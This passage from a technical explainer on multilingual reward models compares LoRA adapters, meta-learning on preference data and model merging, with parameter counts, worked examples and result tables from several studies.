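An adapter changes how the model processes text, so it can do more than a head. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ takes d_in numbers and returns d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r limits how complex the change can be. Each adapted matrix needs r(d_in + d_out) new parameters. At rank 16, one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs:

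| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feedforward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feedforward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feedforward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 294,912 |
| Total per layer | | | 1,310,720 |

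The model has 32 layers, so one adapter has 41.9 million parameters, about 0.5 percent of the full model, and takes up 84 MB. Adapters for 23 languages have 965 million parameters in total and take up 1.9 GB. Adapter size is proportional to rank, so the 23 adapters would take up 0.24 GB at rank 2 and 7.7 GB at rank 64.

A shared model may need only small adapters. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compared eight adapter methods on Llama-3.1-8B by training them to predict text in up to 200 languages. Among ranks from 2 to 64, tested in ten languages, rank 2 gave the best results overall. The adapters helped low-resource languages most but consistently lowered reading comprehension, which a reward model depends on. These adapters learned from ordinary text, so a different rank might work better for training on preference pairs.

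Most of the methods that Srivastava and colleagues tested use several adapters, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the output is

W₀x + Σₑ ωₑBₑAₑx

The simplest router uses the language label, setting ω to 1 for the matching adapter and 0 for the rest. A learned router can choose separately for each token, which might help with a prompt that mixes Hindi and English. It could also find useful groups of languages without the developer defining families in advance.

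Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, compared separate adapters with a single shared one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at rank 16 to answer questions about values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, such as what to do in an everyday moral dilemma. They had only 790 questions in Chinese, 366 in Indonesian and 203 in Sinhala, before augmentation. The table gives accuracy:

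| Language | Separate adapters | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8 | 78.5 |
| Indonesian | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| Sinhala | 83.4 | 87.3 |

Sharing an adapter helped the two languages with the least data and made almost no difference in Chinese. (The headline comparison gives 89.0 for Sinhala with the shared adapter, but that version also had 85 extra Sinhala questions.) These models choose an answer to a question about values, while a reward model has to compare long answers to any prompt. Tests that compare one adapter per language with a shared adapter in scalar reward models, using the same training pairs, are hard to find.

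Separate adapters also complicate serving. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) points out that the system has to select, load and cache adapters, and move them between processors. In its translation experiments, adapters matched full fine-tuning but took about 1.6 times as long to train. Separately trained heads and adapters can also produce scores on different scales, as separate reward models can.

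### Fine-tuning a shared model on the target language

A developer can also build a language-specific reward model by training it on several languages first and then on the target language alone. Each language needs its own copy of the parameters, unless the developer freezes the shared model and trains one adapter per language.

Ordinary joint training looks for parameters that work well immediately. Lin and colleagues instead look for parameters that will work well after a little more training, an approach called meta-learning. Lin and colleagues adapt a standard method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), to preference data. Joint training minimises the average of Lₖ(φ) over languages, while their objective is the average of

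Lₖ(φ − α∇Lₖ(φ))

Here ∇Lₖ(φ) is the gradient of the loss in language k, and α is the size of a trial step. The objective is therefore the loss after one training step on that language. If α is zero, it reduces to joint training.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose a batch of languages at random.
2. For each one, draw some preference pairs and take one trial step from the shared parameters φ, which gives temporary parameters φₖ.
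3. Draw new pairs in the same language and compute the gradient of the loss at φₖ.
4. Average these gradients over the batch, move φ in the opposite direction and discard the temporary parameters.

To adapt the reward model to a new language, the developer starts from the final φ and runs ordinary gradient descent on that language's pairs.

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, the French loss is 2φ² and the Korean loss is ½(φ − 1)². The best value is 0 for French and 1 for Korean, but the French loss is steeper, so a single step corrects more of the error in French. With α at 0.2, the methods settle at different starting points:

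| Method | Starting φ | Average loss at the start | Average loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| Meta-learning, first-order | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.050 |
| Meta-learning, exact | 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.032 |

The meta-learned starting points are worse before adaptation but better after it, so a meta-learned reward model is a poor choice for a developer who wants to use one model everywhere without adapting it. The starting points lie closer to the Korean optimum because the model can adapt quickly to French. Lin and colleagues use the first-order version of meta-learning, which requires less computation because it ignores how the trial step changes with φ.

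Lin and colleagues also prove that, for a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the algorithm gets close to the best starting point. The remaining distance is proportional to α and to how much the gradients differ between languages. For DPO, they show that meta-learning can need fewer adaptation steps than training on the target language alone. Most of that advantage comes from training on other languages, which joint training also does. The extra advantage over joint training is proportional to α and depends on the shapes of the languages' losses, so the theory doesn't guarantee that meta-learning will beat joint training.

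### Results with 100 to 40,000 target pairs

The main experiments used Okapi's translated instructions and ChatGPT rankings. Lin and colleagues took French, Catalan or Romanian as the target and trained on the other four languages from a group of five that also included Italian and Spanish. They compared three ways of training:

- Target only: training on pairs in the target language.
- Joint: ordinary training on the other four languages, then on the target.
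- Meta-learned: meta-learning on the other four languages, then training on the target.

"Joint" therefore has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the shared stage leaves out the target language and a fine-tuning stage follows. The table gives win rates against the untrained policy for BLOOM 7.1B with DPO:

| Language | Target pairs | Target only | Joint | Meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
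| French | 100 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| French | 8,000 | 64.9 | 56.9 | 65.2 |
| French | 40,000 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Catalan | 100 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Romanian | 100 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 62.8 |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 |

Meta-learning did best with 100 and 8,000 target pairs, and joint training with 40,000. Lin and colleagues expected meta-learning's advantage to shrink because 40,000 target pairs outweigh what the model learned earlier. That doesn't explain why joint training, which used the same earlier data, still beat target-only training.

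The French results are especially odd. Joint training beat target-only training by 6.4 points with 100 French pairs, trailed it by 8.0 points with 8,000, and beat it by 6.3 points with 40,000. If more French data gradually made the other languages unnecessary, the lead would shrink steadily. Joint training also did slightly worse with 8,000 French pairs than with 100. The larger settings have no repeated runs, and the 40,000-pair runs lasted ten times as many steps as the others, so the reversal may come from chance or training length and is weak evidence that joint training harms French at medium amounts of data.

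With the much smaller Gemma 3 270M, meta-learning's lead under DPO grew with more data. With 4,000 pairs, meta-learning had an average win rate of 75.2 percent in the three languages, compared with 73.5 percent for joint training and 63.0 percent for target-only training. With 40,000 pairs, it had 79.4 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for joint training and 64.1 percent for target-only training.

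DPO has no separate reward model, so the RLHF experiments are closer to the choice between reward models. In these, Lin and colleagues adapted a BLOOM 1.7B reward model to the target language and used it to train Gemma 270M by reinforcement learning:

| Language | Target pairs | Target only | Joint | Meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 49.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| French | 12,000 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
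| French | 40,000 | 64.9 | 74.9 | 72.3 |
| Catalan | 100 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Catalan | 12,000 | 50.3 | 57.7 | 63.0 |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 69.7 |
| Romanian | 100 | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Romanian | 12,000 | 76.2 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Joint training beat target-only training in every row, and its results were often close to those of meta-learning. In an experiment that used BLOOM 7.1B as both policy and reward model, with 8,000 target pairs, meta-learning beat target-only training by 9.5 points in French, 16.4 in Catalan and 12.3 in Romanian. That experiment did not test joint training.

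All the languages so far are Romance. With 100 target pairs, Lin and colleagues also adapted Gemma's training from Romance languages to more distant ones:

| Language | DPO: target only | Joint | Meta-learned | RLHF: target only | Joint | Meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| Slovak | 64.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Indonesian | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 |
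| Malayalam | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.0 | – | – | – |
| Kannada | 59.3 | 57.4 | 78.4 | – | – | – |

Meta-learning's lead over joint training was generally larger here than in French or Catalan. A separate test suggests that the training languages need not be from the same family as the target language. Lin and colleagues adapted BLOOM to French with 100 pairs and got similar results from three sets of training languages: four Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; and Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada.

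Lin and colleagues plot reward-model accuracy during adaptation to 100 pairs in Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, averaged over three runs, but give no table of values. The meta-learned reward models were more accurate than the baseline throughout adaptation in all three languages. In Slovak, this barely improved the policy, whose win rate was 77.3 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for target-only training. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

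The policy results can't isolate the reward model's contribution either. In the meta-learned RLHF runs with Gemma, the policy also went through meta-learning during supervised fine-tuning, so some of its advantage over target-only training may come from a better starting policy. A cleaner test would train the same starting policy with each reward model.

### How far to trust the win rates

The judge in these experiments was another reward model, with the same architecture as those used in training, and it was trained on the full Okapi preference data. A high win rate therefore means that the policy's answers match the patterns in ChatGPT's rankings, including any biases. No humans judged the answers, and the judge model could share weaknesses with the reward model used to train the policy.

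The untrained policy is also a weak baseline. In a Romanian example, the untrained Gemma replied in English to a request for three marketing strategies. The meta-learned policy replied mostly in Romanian, but with malformed and repetitive sentences. Its win rate of about 80 percent probably comes partly from using the right language. BLOOM dates from 2022 and Gemma 270M is tiny, so a current base model that already writes good Romanian may gain much less.

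Meta-learning takes a modest amount of compute. Training BLOOM 7.1B as a reward model on one Nvidia H200 took ten hours with meta-learning and eight with joint training, and adapting it to 100 pairs took 15 minutes. At that rate, a developer could meta-train once and adapt to 23 languages in just under 16 hours total. Lin and colleagues trained BLOOM with LoRA, so each adapted version needs only a small set of new parameters.

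### Merging monolingual models

Merging starts with separately trained models and combines their parameters without further training. The models must come from the same base, so that each parameter has a comparable role. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ = Σₖ wₖθₖ, with weights that add up to 1

A common alternative, TIES, merges each model's changes from the base model. It discards small changes, picks a direction (increase or decrease) for each parameter where the models disagree, and averages only the changes in that direction.

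In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere (2024) used TIES to merge versions of Aya 23 8B fine-tuned separately in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. The merged model beat one trained on all six languages together, by up to 3.8 points in win rate and 6.6 in reduction of harmful answers. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better still, by about 6 points in win rate and 2 in harm reduction. Aakanksha and colleagues see this as a sign of interference between languages. But the three languages are also more closely related than the full six, so either the number of languages or their similarity could be responsible.

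More recent work also finds that adding languages to a merge can reduce accuracy. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) gave a base model extra pretraining in Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, then merged it with the instruction-tuned version of the same base. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging in Basque alone raised average accuracy on Basque benchmarks from 49.3 to 58.4 percent, while merging in all four languages raised it only to 51.7 percent. In most cases, merging also made the model worse at following instructions.

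How well merging works seems to depend on whether the models produce the same kind of output. Gain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They measured quality with chrF, which compares character sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Direction | Base model | Separate models, each in its own language | Best merged model |
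|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 32.1 | 58.5 | 48.5 |
| From English | 22.9 | 51.6 | 23.7 |

The merged model kept much of the improvement when every model wrote in English, but almost none when each wrote in a different language. The separately trained models had developed incompatible representations in their last layers, which produce the output. Merging language adapters failed, with average scores below 1, although the same adapters worked well when the researchers switched between them. In *MERGE³* (2025), by contrast, a merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat each of them on the ARC science questions, which only required choosing an answer. Dutch accuracy rose from 50 to 69 percent.

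Scalar reward models all output a number, so merging them may be more like merging models that all write English. They would probably still need to start from the same scoring head, because two heads with different random starting weights can rely on different features, and their average may fit neither language. This is a guess, because all these studies merged models that write or choose answers. In the nearest test, by Doddapaneni and colleagues, a merged judge did worse than separate judges in low-resource languages. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges reward models, but to carry preferences from text to images rather than between languages.

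The Basque results suggest another experiment. A developer could take an English-trained reward model and add the difference between a Basque-adapted base model and the original base:

θ = θ_reward + w(θ_Basque − θ_base)

This would add knowledge of Basque without any Basque preference pairs, and the developer could reuse the same difference for every new reward model built on that base. Valero and colleagues mention reward models as a possible use of merging but did not test this use. A first test could measure pairwise accuracy in Basque and English as w increases from 0 to 1, and compare the results with those of a reward model trained directly on the Basque-adapted base.
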